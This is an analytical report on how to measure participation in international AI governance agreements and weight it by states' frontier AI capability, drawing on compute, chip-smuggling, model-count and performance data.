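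Adding more recent texts would change the score, and the direction depends on which texts are added. If an analyst extends the sample to ten with the Paris summit statement, the New Delhi declaration and the World AI Cooperation Organization, China has joined five of the ten and the United States eight. If the three additions are instead the 2024 blueprint on military AI, the Pax Silica Declaration and the AI Opportunity Partnership, China has joined two and the United States all ten. Both samples consist of real and fairly prominent instruments.

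The indices described below each cover between 20 and 80 countries, so none of them updates the figure of 118. The newer New Delhi declaration gives a rough minimum for the number of newly included states. It has 91 participants, and only 75 states had joined any of the UN body's seven initiatives, so at least 16 participants were not among those 75. Some of the 91 are organisations, so the number of newly included states could be slightly lower than 16. It could also be considerably higher, since it is unlikely that all 75 signed.

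### The argument over what the count shows

The advisory body's draft leaked before publication, and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, criticized the count. Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint*, argued that the G7's lead is neither surprising nor alarming, because its members are the countries where AI has advanced the most and so have the most urgent need to act and the resources to do it. Kerry added that small groups of like-minded states can move faster and agree on more than a body of 193 with very different interests.

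Kerry's second objection was that the count misses indirect participation. The G7 invites leaders from the African Union and from non-member countries to its summits. Kerry listed 19 countries from the global South that belonged to at least one of four groups: the OECD, the Global Partnership, the participants at Bletchley, and the 53 nations supporting the Hiroshima Process, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. Kerry also rejected the premise that AI needs comprehensive global governance, arguing that a network of overlapping bodies is more flexible than a central one and keeps working when one part fails. Kerry cited a Council of Europe tally of some 450 AI governance initiatives, though many come from companies, universities and civil society.

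The point about the G7 explains why the United States is in every initiative, but not why China is in two. According to Schwab and colleagues, China is one of the two countries where developers build most of the leading models. They classify five of the G7's seven members (Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom) as middle powers that host no frontier developer. If need and capability decided who leads, the list of states with full scores would be quite different.

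Indirect participation is an even weaker objection, because attending as a guest is not joining. Most of the 19 countries already score above zero in the UN count. Brunei, Laos and Thailand score zero because the advisory body did not sample the Hiroshima supporters' group. Including that group would have somewhat lowered the count of 118 countries with a score of zero. Kerry also wrote that all UN members took part in adopting the UNESCO Recommendation, which overstates the number by three.

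The United Nations advisory body gave two arguments for wider representation. The first was equity. AI affects everyone, so more countries, and especially communities that have been shut out of such decisions in the past, should have a meaningful part in deciding how to govern it. The body said that access to computing power, the governance of training data, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in armed conflict get too little attention when a few regions set the agenda.

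The body's second argument was that narrow membership makes agreements less effective. It argued that a regime must be global to prevent arms races and a race to the bottom on safety, and to deal with incidents that cross borders. It accepted that selective groups were understandable at an early stage, when governments were still experimenting, but doubted that leaving an agreement open to later members would bring in enough countries quickly enough.

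The count directly supports the first argument, since it shows which states were absent. It gives much less support to the second, because it does not show that any of the seven initiatives would have reduced more risk if the 118 states that stayed outside had joined. The advisory body came close to raising this problem in a footnote. It held that red lines, meaning absolute prohibitions, would be enforceable only with global support, while observing that a given AI system gets cheaper over time and the most advanced systems get more expensive. Falling prices put a given capability within reach of more countries, which is a reason to want wide membership, but rising costs at the frontier keep the newest capabilities in a few countries.

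### Indices in which participation is one ingredient

An index combines many measurements into a score for each country. The score depends on which measurements the index includes and how much weight each one gets. Published AI governance indices usually give very little weight to joining agreements.

The AGILE Index is the clearest case. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, scored 40 countries on 43 indicators. The team works mostly at institutes in Beijing. One of the index's 17 dimensions is engagement in global AI governance, and it has two indicators. One is membership of the committee on AI at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes technical standards. The other is participation in nine agreements and events:

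- the G20 AI Principles
- the UNESCO Recommendation
- the 2023 call to action and the 2024 blueprint on military AI
- the Bletchley Declaration
- the Seoul Ministerial Statement
- the Global Digital Compact, a UN text of 2024
- the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes
- the Paris summit statement

Zeng and colleagues' list of nine shares only three items with the UN body's seven. The United States joined seven of the nine, missing the UNESCO and Paris texts. China joined six, missing the Seoul statement, the military blueprint and the safety institutes' meeting. The gap between the two countries is therefore one, compared with five on the UN body's list. The choice of items can produce this difference without either team making a mistake. Zeng and colleagues also found that France, Japan and South Korea had taken part in everything on their list, but South Korea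 could not have had a full score on the UN body's because it was outside the Council of Europe's drafting group and the G7.

The index is a simple average of four pillars, and engagement is one of seven equally weighted dimensions in the pillar on governance instruments, so it counts for 1/28 of the final score, or 3.6%. ISO membership makes up half of that, which leaves 1.8% for the nine agreements and events together. If the nine count equally, a country that joins one more gains about 0.2 points on a scale of 100.

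The overall ranking is a poor measure of cooperation. The pillar on AI development, which includes patents, data centres and large AI systems, carries seven times the weight of engagement. China overtook the United States for first place between the 2024 and 2025 editions, which the team attributed mainly to American domestic policy, particularly the repeal of an executive order on AI safety.

The *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*, from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, also covers 40 economies. It gives equal weight to capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability, which are measured by 37 indicators. The United States comes first with 77.5 points and China second with 71.4, far above the average of 39.3. China leads on inclusiveness, which includes credit for releasing models that anyone can download and for helping developing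 countries build digital infrastructure. A government or its companies can do these things without joining any agreement.

Both indices add capability to their other scores, so a country with strong companies gains points whether or not its government has joined any agreement. Capability coverage requires a different calculation, in which a non-member adds nothing, however capable it is.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) covers more countries, 80 in all. The centre, an American research and advocacy group, began in 2021 by rating 30 countries on 12 metrics of how well their AI policies fit democratic values. It later added a metric for whether countries have implemented the UNESCO Recommendation, which is a harder test than whether they adopted it. Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom led the 2025 ranking.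 The two countries that top the Chinese indices were not among them.

The same publication shows how a counting rule can affect a headline figure. In April 2025 the Center for AI and Digital Policy reported that 41 countries had endorsed the Council of Europe's convention. Eighteen months later the official register listed only 20 states and the EU. The most likely explanation is that the centre counted the EU's signature as 27 countries and added 14 others. This method is defensible for a treaty, but a reader who compared 41 with 20 would conclude that half the signatories had left.

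### Assessments that look beyond signatures

Two studies from 2026 come closer to measuring what countries do after they join. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), assesses how ready 24 countries are to deal with the risks of frontier AI. The team prepared it for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, and used evidence up to the end of August 2026. Each of its 22 indicators places a country in one of five tiers, which are S (the highest), A, B, C and D. The team deliberately calculated no overall scores or rankings, so participation has no weight in a total.

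Indicator 6.1 covers participation in international mechanisms. The researchers answer six yes-or-no questions about each country:

1. Does it belong to a specialist international body on AI safety or governance?
2. Has it taken part in AI governance through the UN, the OECD, UNESCO or similar forums since 2024?
3. Is it a participating member of the ISO committee on AI?
4. Has it signed an international joint statement or similar document on AI?
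5. Does it take part in joint evaluations of AI systems or share methods for them?
6. Has it hosted an international conference on AI governance since 2024?

Tier S requires six yes answers. Tier A requires a yes to questions 2 and 3 and to at least one of 1, 5 and 6. Tier B requires a yes to question 2 and to at least one of 1, 3, 4 and 6. Tier C requires a yes to at least one of 2, 3 and 4. The remaining countries get a D.

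Signing agreements matters little under these rules, because a country that has signed one statement gets the same yes as a country that has signed 20. A country that has signed every declaration since Bletchley and takes part in UN talks, but does nothing else on the list, is placed in tier B. A country that has signed nothing gets an A if it takes part in UN talks, sits on the ISO committee and has hosted a conference. The scheme limits how much easy signatures can inflate a score, but it treats hosting a conference as equal to joint testing of AI systems.

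The results suggest a real difference between joining and doing. According to Qiao and colleagues, more than half of the 24 countries reached tier S or A on participation, but fewer than 30% did on the next indicator, which covers sharing information about risks and holding joint exercises. To reach tier A on that indicator, a country must have taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario. The two indicators differ in difficulty as well as subject, so the size of the gap deserves little weight, but its direction is what one would expect if meetings take less effort than operational cooperation.

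These sources have different publishers but are not fully independent. Yi Zeng leads the AGILE team, co-led the World Internet Conference assessment, and was a member of the UN advisory body.

Schwab and colleagues mapped domestic rules in 19 middle powers and the EU, chosen because none hosts a frontier developer. They considered participation in international AI governance only when checking that the sample spanned a reasonable range. For that check, they scored each jurisdiction on six equally weighted clusters, one of which was participation. The scores ran from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France, and played no part in the study's findings.

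The findings cover rules for general-purpose AI in four areas: assessment of large-scale risks, model evaluation, prohibitions, and reporting of serious incidents. The researchers recorded the legal force of each provision. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. Yet 16 of the 20 belong to the Hiroshima supporters' group, and 14 to the Global Partnership.

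This is the closest any of these sources comes to measuring depth, but it measures national law and does not show whether an international agreement caused that law. The sample also deliberately excludes the United States and China, so the study cannot show what the governments with the most direct power over frontier developers require of them.

Its researchers recorded a confirmed absence when they had completed a search and found no provision, and marked the coverage as uncertain when they could not be sure. This distinction would improve any count of participation, because an empty cell in many membership tables could mean either, and a total counts both as a no.

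None of the six sources weights a country's membership by its share of frontier capability.

| Source | What it counts | Coverage | Date | Role of joining agreements | Treatment of capability and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Membership of seven non-UN initiatives | 193 countries | Sept 2024 | The whole count | Neither |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy | Fit of national AI policies with democratic values | 80 countries | April 2025 | A minor part | No capability; considers how countries implement the UNESCO text |
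| Zeng and colleagues | 43 indicators of AI development and governance | 40 countries | July 2025 | 1/28 of the total, shared with ISO membership | Capability added as a separate quarter; no depth |
| Center for Global AI Innovative Governance | 37 indicators in four dimensions | 40 economies | July 2026 | Not one of the four dimensions | Capability added as a separate quarter; no depth |
| Schwab and colleagues | Domestic provisions on general-purpose AI | 19 jurisdictions and the EU | Aug 2026 | Only a check on the sample | No capability; records the legal force of domestic rules |
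| Qiao and colleagues | 22 indicators of readiness for frontier AI risks | 24 countries | Nov 2026 | Part of one indicator; no total | No capability; the top tier on participation requires joint evaluations |

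## Measuring which states hold frontier capability

To weight an agreement's members by capability, an analyst needs a figure for each state. Analysts commonly use four measures. All four put the United States first and China second, but the gap between the two countries varies widely by measure.

| Measure | What it captures | Latest figures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute | Capacity to train and run AI | United States 72%, China about 10% of compute since 2022 | Location does not show who uses the chips |
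| Training compute of released models | Scale of the models that developers have published | The two countries together hold nearly all of it | Developers often keep the figure secret |
| Number of notable models | Size and variety of a country's AI research | United States 59, China 35 for 2025 | A minor model counts as much as a frontier one |
| Performance of the best model | Distance from the frontier | Best Chinese model 2.7% behind in March 2026 | Leaves out unreleased models and the scale of use |

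### Installed compute

The most recent estimate of where the world's AI chips are comes from *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. In October 2026, Epoch estimated that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

The method relies on customs records. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). A chip bound for a data centre anywhere else must therefore cross at least one border, and each crossing should leave a record in both the exporting and importing countries. Epoch AI combines these trade flows with data on domestic production, because a chip made and sold inside China never passes through customs.

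The type of chip matters as much as the number. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute, because it relies more on weaker chips, partly as a result of US export controls. On these figures, the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, so counting chips would nearly double China's apparent share of compute. H100-equivalents correct for this imperfectly, because Epoch AI converts chips by their top speed on one kind of low-precision calculation, while their real usefulness depends on the task.

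Customs records can also contradict each other. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). An analyst who trusted the Malaysian records would attribute about $3 billion of servers to Malaysia instead of China.

Older figures come from lists of individual sites. In Epoch AI's May 2025 list of clusters (large groups of connected chips), the United States had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance and China had 15%. Epoch AI compiled the list from company announcements and press reports. When it didn't know how many chips a site had, it often estimated the number from the site's power supply.

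Such a list misses clusters that have not been announced. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the cluster data in its analysis, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because little information about China's computing infrastructure is public. Coverage is also incomplete outside China. A July 2026 list included more than 60 very large data centres, three of them in China. Their combined capacity was equal to only about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, and some were still under construction (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*).

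The cluster list was a snapshot of known sites, whereas the customs estimate adds up several years of deliveries, so the drop from 15% to 10% does not show that China lost a third of its share. Some of the drop may still be real, since 何 reports that the United States took 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026.

A country's share of the world's AI compute can change quickly because most of the chips are new. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the past year's sales make up about 60% of all AI compute ever sold. A country that had no AI chips but bought 20% of next year's output would finish the year with about 12% of the world's stock.

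China seems unlikely to catch up this way with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly 3% of the world's stock. The 90% confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

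The estimate combines two approaches. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers reduced this total to allow for false allegations and failed shipments, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The second approach multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each sells. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively, which is fairly good agreement for such different evidence.

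Most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling goes undetected. The researchers assumed that between 10% and 80% of it had been detected. Before any discount for false allegations, 300,000 known chips would imply a total of 3 million at the low detection rate and 375,000 at the high one.

The known total also depends heavily on two cases, which account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the researchers' table. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, where Nvidia could not find about 50,000 chips during an audit. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) notes that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Excluding Megaspeed would reduce the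 alleged total by about two-fifths, but it would reduce the researchers' final estimate by less, because they had allowed for the possibility that none of its chips reached China. Grunewald also cites press reports of smuggling, including a claim that one intermediary helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China.

The alleged 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents equal about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, so the legal stock was about 1.2 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million. Adding the range for smuggling gives China a total of 1.5 to 2.8 million, or about 7% to 14% of the world's compute. Even the top of that range is about a fifth of the American share.

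### Location, ownership and use

A chip can be located in one country, belong to a company from a second and train models for a developer in a third. Location and ownership can differ throughout the AI supply chain, which Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide into 137 elements. Swiss companies are linked to nine of these elements, but only one is produced in Switzerland. Four are produced in Vietnam, but Vietnamese companies are linked to only one. Liu and Turobov warn that neither production in a country nor a link to its companies is enough to show that its government controls the activity.

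| Chips | Where they stand | Owner or builder | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Project Rainier | United States | Amazon (United States) | Anthropic (United States) |
| Megaspeed's rented servers | Southeast Asia | Megaspeed (Singapore) | Alibaba and other Chinese companies |
| Planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi | United Arab Emirates | G42 (United Arab Emirates) | US companies and G42 |

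The second phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, planned for 2030, would have 20 million H100-equivalents, according to a very rough estimate in the May 2025 cluster data. Companies had sold that many worldwide by the end of 2025. If this phase is built, counting computing capacity by location would make the Emirates a major AI power, while counting it by user would credit much of the campus to the United States.

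Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Adding the two main data centres of Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, raises the share owned by these six American companies to about 74%. These figures are close to the 72% from customs data only by coincidence, since American companies also own data centres abroad. The China category in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers only chips sold to Chinese companies and leaves out smuggled ones.

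Ownership data do not show who uses the chips either. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip use in December 2025 by five leading developers, all of which are American or have American parent companies.

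| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 31% of all the compute sold by then, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. Companies use much of the rest to recommend posts and advertisements, serve cloud customers or run smaller developers' models. Installed compute is therefore a better measure of how much compute a country could devote to frontier AI than of how much it does.

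Chinese developers rent chips too. According to Grunewald, US rules generally let them use restricted chips in Southeast Asia as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. A rented server in Malaysia counts as Malaysian in customs data and may count as Singaporean in ownership data, so both measures make China look weaker than it is.

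The right basis for assigning capability to a state depends on what an agreement requires governments to do. The state where the chips are located can inspect the building and cut off its power. The chip owner's home state can restrict who the owner rents them to, and the developer's home state can require tests before a model is released. Location is the most practical default because the data on it are best, but an analyst should also report results by owner and by developer wherever they would change a country's rank.

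### Training compute and the number of models

Measuring the compute that went into released models excludes chips used for other purposes, such as selecting advertisements. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg shows the total estimated training compute of each year's models in Epoch AI's database of notable models. By August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. When a model has developers in several countries, the chart divides its compute equally among those countries, regardless of how much each contributed.

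The main problem is secrecy. In May 2026, Epoch AI had only limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models released after early 2025. The largest closed models are mostly American, so the missing data probably makes the American share look too small. Training released models is also only part of the work. Most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, and a country could run many experiments without releasing anything.

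Counting models needs less data. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual statistical report, counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025. Later revisions raised both counts by about a sixth, to 59 and 35, but the ratio between them barely changed, from 1.67 to 1.69. The ratio is therefore more reliable than either count, especially soon after the year ends.

Even an accurate count of notable models is a weak measure of frontier capability, because a model can qualify as notable if researchers cite it often or if it set a record in a narrow field, such as predicting protein structures. A country with three specialised models therefore ranks above a country with one general-purpose model, even if that model is the most capable in the world.

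### Performance and the lag in months

The AI Index also reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. The figure comes from ratings on Arena, a website where visitors see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one.

A percentage gap between these ratings means very little, because they work like chess ratings, where only differences between players matter and the zero point is arbitrary. If the leader has 1,500 points, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and the leader should win about 56% of votes between the two. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any model. The 2.7% gap therefore doesn't mean that China has 97.3% of American capability. Votes on everyday questions may also fail to separate models whose abilities in programming or biology differ greatly.

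A lag in months is easier to interpret. It is the time between the release of an American model that reaches a certain score and the release of the first Chinese model to match it. Epoch AI's January 2026 comparison, which combines many benchmarks, put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. That average runs through the end of 2025, so the current lag could be different. It is also based on release dates, so it doesn't capture any change in how long companies wait before releasing their best models.

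A seven-month lag is surprisingly short given the gap in chips. The training compute of frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the leader uses 2.2 to 2.6 times as much compute as a developer seven months behind that trend. But the United States has about seven times as much installed compute as China.

Part of the explanation is that building a frontier model takes the resources of one large developer, not a whole country. At the end of 2025, China probably had AI chips equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s, including smuggled chips, which was slightly more than OpenAI alone was using. Chinese developers have to share those chips, but they can also rent chips abroad and learn from what American companies publish and release.

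China's shortage of chips affects scale more than performance. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Weak demand or low prices may explain some of that gap, but a country with few chips can also serve fewer users and run fewer experiments at once. Installed compute therefore understates how close China is to the frontier, while the performance of its models suggests that it can run more frontier AI than it actually can.

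### How concentrated capability is

The effective number of holders condenses a list of shares into a single figure. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

N would be 10 if ten states each held a tenth, and 1 if one state held everything. Unequal shares among ten states give a value in between, because squaring gives large holders much more weight than small ones.

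For the October 2026 compute estimate, the American share contributes 0.72² = 0.518 and the Chinese share 0.10² = 0.010. The remaining 18% belongs to other countries. If it is spread over very many countries, it adds almost nothing, and N is about 1 / 0.528 = 1.89. If a single country held all of it, it would add 0.032, and N would be 1.78. The true value must lie between 1.78 and 1.89.

| Data | United States | China | Others | Effective number of holders |
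|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% | 1.8 to 1.9 |
| Clusters, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 1.7 |
| Compute added in the first half of 2026 | 78% | 22% together with others | | 1.5 to 1.6 |

The UN has 193 members, but AI compute is slightly more concentrated than if two states each held half. Uncertainty about smuggling hardly affects this, since raising China's share to 14% and lowering other countries' shares to match still gives an effective number of 1.8 to 1.9 states.

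That stability also shows the limits of the figure, which depends almost entirely on the largest share. It would be nearly the same if China's 10% of chips were split among several small countries instead, although China can build near-frontier models and those countries probably could not. The individual shares are more informative, and an analyst also needs them as weights when combining capability with membership.

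### How quickly capability spreads

These figures all describe the current frontier. The UN advisory body noted that, over time, more countries become able to reach a given level of capability.

Growth in the supply of chips is one reason. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, according to Epoch AI. By the end of 2025, a country with about 0.5% of the world's AI chips had the same amount of compute.

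Developers also learn to do more with the same compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Chips have also become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these trends cut the cost of training a model of a given ability almost fourfold a year. A model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $2 million three years later, if the trends continued and the developer had the necessary skill.

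The price of using a model of a given ability has fallen even faster. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that it was dropping between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance.

A state can use open-weight models without repeating the training. Their developers publish the weights (the numbers that training produces), so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones. This is less than the average lag for Chinese models, possibly because the sample also includes American open-weight models, such as Meta's. Benchmarks may overstate the ability of models whose developers have prepared for them, so the lag in practical use could be longer.

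Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but they run all over the world. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that data centres full of American chips now help these models spread by serving them. A country with no developer and few chips can use such a model through a foreign cloud service or run a copy at home. Once people have downloaded the weights, no government can recall every copy.

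The number of states that hold frontier capability depends on what counts as holding it. Judging by released models, only the United States and, some months behind, China can train a model at the frontier. But people in almost any country can run a model roughly as capable as the best one from about a year earlier.

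## Combining membership with capability

An analyst can weight membership by capability by adding up the members' shares of the world's frontier capability instead of counting members. By the October 2026 compute estimate, the United States would add 72 percentage points to an agreement's total by joining, and China would add about 10. All other countries together account for the remaining 18.

### The formula and its bounds

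If M is the set of states that have joined an instrument, and sᵢ is the share of world capability held by state i on a stated measure, the instrument's capability coverage is:

C(M) = Σ sᵢ, summed over every state i in M

Each state counts once, however many signatures cover it. For example, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the Commission had signed for the whole EU, but Germany, Greece and the Netherlands also joined separately. If an analyst credits the EU's signature with the shares of all 27 member states, adding those three states' shares again would count them twice.

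An analyst can put bounds on the members' total share without knowing every state's share. Here only the shares of the United States and China are known, so the minimum counts whichever of them are members. The maximum adds the remaining 18%, as if the other members held all of it. An instrument that includes the United States but not China therefore covers at least 72% and at most 72% + 18% = 90%.

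The maximum is almost always too high, because few instruments include every other country that has AI chips. Taiwan, for instance, is not a UN member and cannot join most of these instruments.

### Coverage of the main instruments

The table shows coverage alongside breadth and the depth code, which runs from 0 (shared language) to 3 (a legal duty that others can verify).

| Instrument | States | Breadth | Depth code | Capability coverage |
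|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 | 15% | 0 | 82–100% |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | 58 | 30% | 0 or 1 | 10–28% |
| New Delhi declaration | Up to 91 | About 45% | 0 | 82–100% |
| Council of Europe convention, by signature | 20 + EU | 10% | 2, once in force | 72–90% |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 | 20% | 1 | 10–28% |
| San Francisco Declaration (Pax Silica) | 10 | 5% | 1 | 72–90% |
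| Paris Call, 2026 | 6 | 3% | 1 | 0–18% |

The 2025 Paris summit statement has about twice as many members as the Bletchley Declaration but at most about a third of the coverage. The San Francisco Declaration has about a quarter as many members as the Shanghai organisation, but its coverage is at least two and a half times as high. In both comparisons, the difference in coverage comes from whether the United States joined.

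The Paris Call scores 1 for depth because its governments promise to give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, and an outsider could check whether they do. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states and ten companies on 9 November, when the text was still open to endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitted Sakana AI, for a total of nine states and nine companies. With the three new states, the coverage range was still 0–18%. The Dutch version also added verification to a list of urgent priorities.

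The original Pax Silica Declaration gained more signatories, and its range did not change either. ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, counted 25 signatories by August 2026, up from seven at the launch. The founders included the United States, so the range was 72–90% from the start. The newcomers probably raised the true figure somewhat, but by no more than 18 points in total. The same limit applies to the November text. The Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* reported that US officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign next, but only China's signature could take coverage above 90%.

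Comparing membership lists can show which of two agreements covers more compute even when their coverage ranges overlap. Bletchley's range is 82–100% and the San Francisco Declaration's is 72–90%, but nine of the ten San Francisco signatories also endorsed Bletchley. The exception is Qatar, so the San Francisco Declaration could cover more only if Qatar had more compute than China and all the other Bletchley countries outside the San Francisco group combined.

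### Signature and ratification

Coverage also depends on which act of joining an analyst counts. The Council of Europe's convention gives three very different results:

- **Signed:** 72–90%, because the United States has signed and China has not.
- **Ratified:** 0–18%, because only the EU has ratified.
- **In force:** 0%, because the convention does not yet bind anyone.

A government could quote the first figure to present the convention as a success, and a critic could quote the last. Both would be correct for October 2026. The convention could also enter into force without its binding coverage ever reaching the first figure, since ratification by the EU and four European states would be enough. It would then bind states with at most 18% of the world's compute.

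The middle figure probably understates what the EU's ratification could achieve, because location-based shares don't account for the EU's influence abroad. EU rules also apply to systems that American companies train on American chips and sell in Europe.

The Shanghai organisation shows the opposite pattern. When only China had ratified, breadth was 0.5% by ratification and 20% by signature. Coverage was about 10% by ratification and at least that by signature. The gap between signing and ratifying matters much less for coverage when the member with most of the capability ratifies first.

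### Why the three measures should stay separate

Multiplying breadth, depth and coverage into one score can give very different agreements the same number. Breadth times coverage is between 0.037 and 0.047 for the San Francisco Declaration and between 0.030 and 0.084 for the 2025 Paris statement. A score of 0.04 could therefore describe either a group of ten that includes the United States or a group of 58 without it.

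Including depth makes the problem worse. The depth codes are ordered categories, so a 2 marks a stronger kind of promise than a 1, but not one twice as strong. The codes could just as well run from 1 to 4, and that change alone can reverse a ranking. The table below uses minimum coverage and treats the convention as in force for every signatory.

| Depth scale | New Delhi | Council of Europe convention |
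|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0.45 × 0.82 × 0 = 0 | 0.104 × 0.72 × 2 = 0.15 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.45 × 0.82 × 1 = 0.37 | 0.104 × 0.72 × 3 = 0.22 |

Relabelling the scale moves New Delhi's score above the convention's, although neither text nor its membership has changed. Adding the three measures instead of multiplying them would avoid the zeros, but an analyst would then have to decide how many extra members make up for a weaker promise, a political judgement that a single score hides.

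An analyst who has to choose between agreements can set a minimum for each measure instead, such as a depth of at least 2 and coverage of at least 80%. None of the instruments in the table meets both conditions. Choosing the minimums also takes judgement, but anyone can see them and argue for different ones.

### Changing the weights

Another way to test the ranking is to weight states by the number of notable AI models their developers produced. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports 59 American and 35 Chinese models for 2025 but gives no world total. If all other countries together produced x models, the American share is 59 / (94 + x) and the Chinese share is 35 / (94 + x). The next table covers values of x from 0 to 20, a range chosen for illustration.

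| Who has joined | Examples | Coverage by compute | Coverage by notable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Bletchley, New Delhi | 82–100% | 82–100% |
| United States only | San Francisco Declaration, Council of Europe convention by signature | 72–90% | 52–69% |
| China only | Paris statement of 2025, World AI Cooperation Organization | 10–28% | 31–48% |
| Neither | Paris Call | 0–18% | 0–18% |

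The four groups stay in the same order when weighted by model count instead of compute. By model count, the Paris Call clearly covers less than the Shanghai organisation, a ranking that is uncertain by compute because their ranges overlap between 10% and 18%.

The distances between the groups change much more. Replacing the United States with China lowers an agreement's coverage by 62 points when measured by compute, but by only 21 to 26 when measured by model count. It is fairly safe to say that the San Francisco Declaration covers more of the frontier than the Shanghai organisation, but whether it covers several times as much depends on the choice of weights. The first claim is certain if other countries produced fewer than 24 models, the gap between the American and Chinese counts. Otherwise, it could fail only if the Shanghai organisation's members had built nearly all of those models,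 which is unlikely because the San Francisco signatories include Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

Weights based on performance can change the result completely. Suppose every country whose best model is within a certain number of months of the frontier gets equal weight. China lags by about seven months on average, so a six-month cut-off counts only the United States, and the San Francisco Declaration covers 100% of capability while the Shanghai organisation covers 0%. With a twelve-month cut-off, each covers 50%, assuming no third country is that close. Because a country just inside the cut-off gets full weight and one just outside gets none, an analyst who uses this method should report results for several cut-offs.

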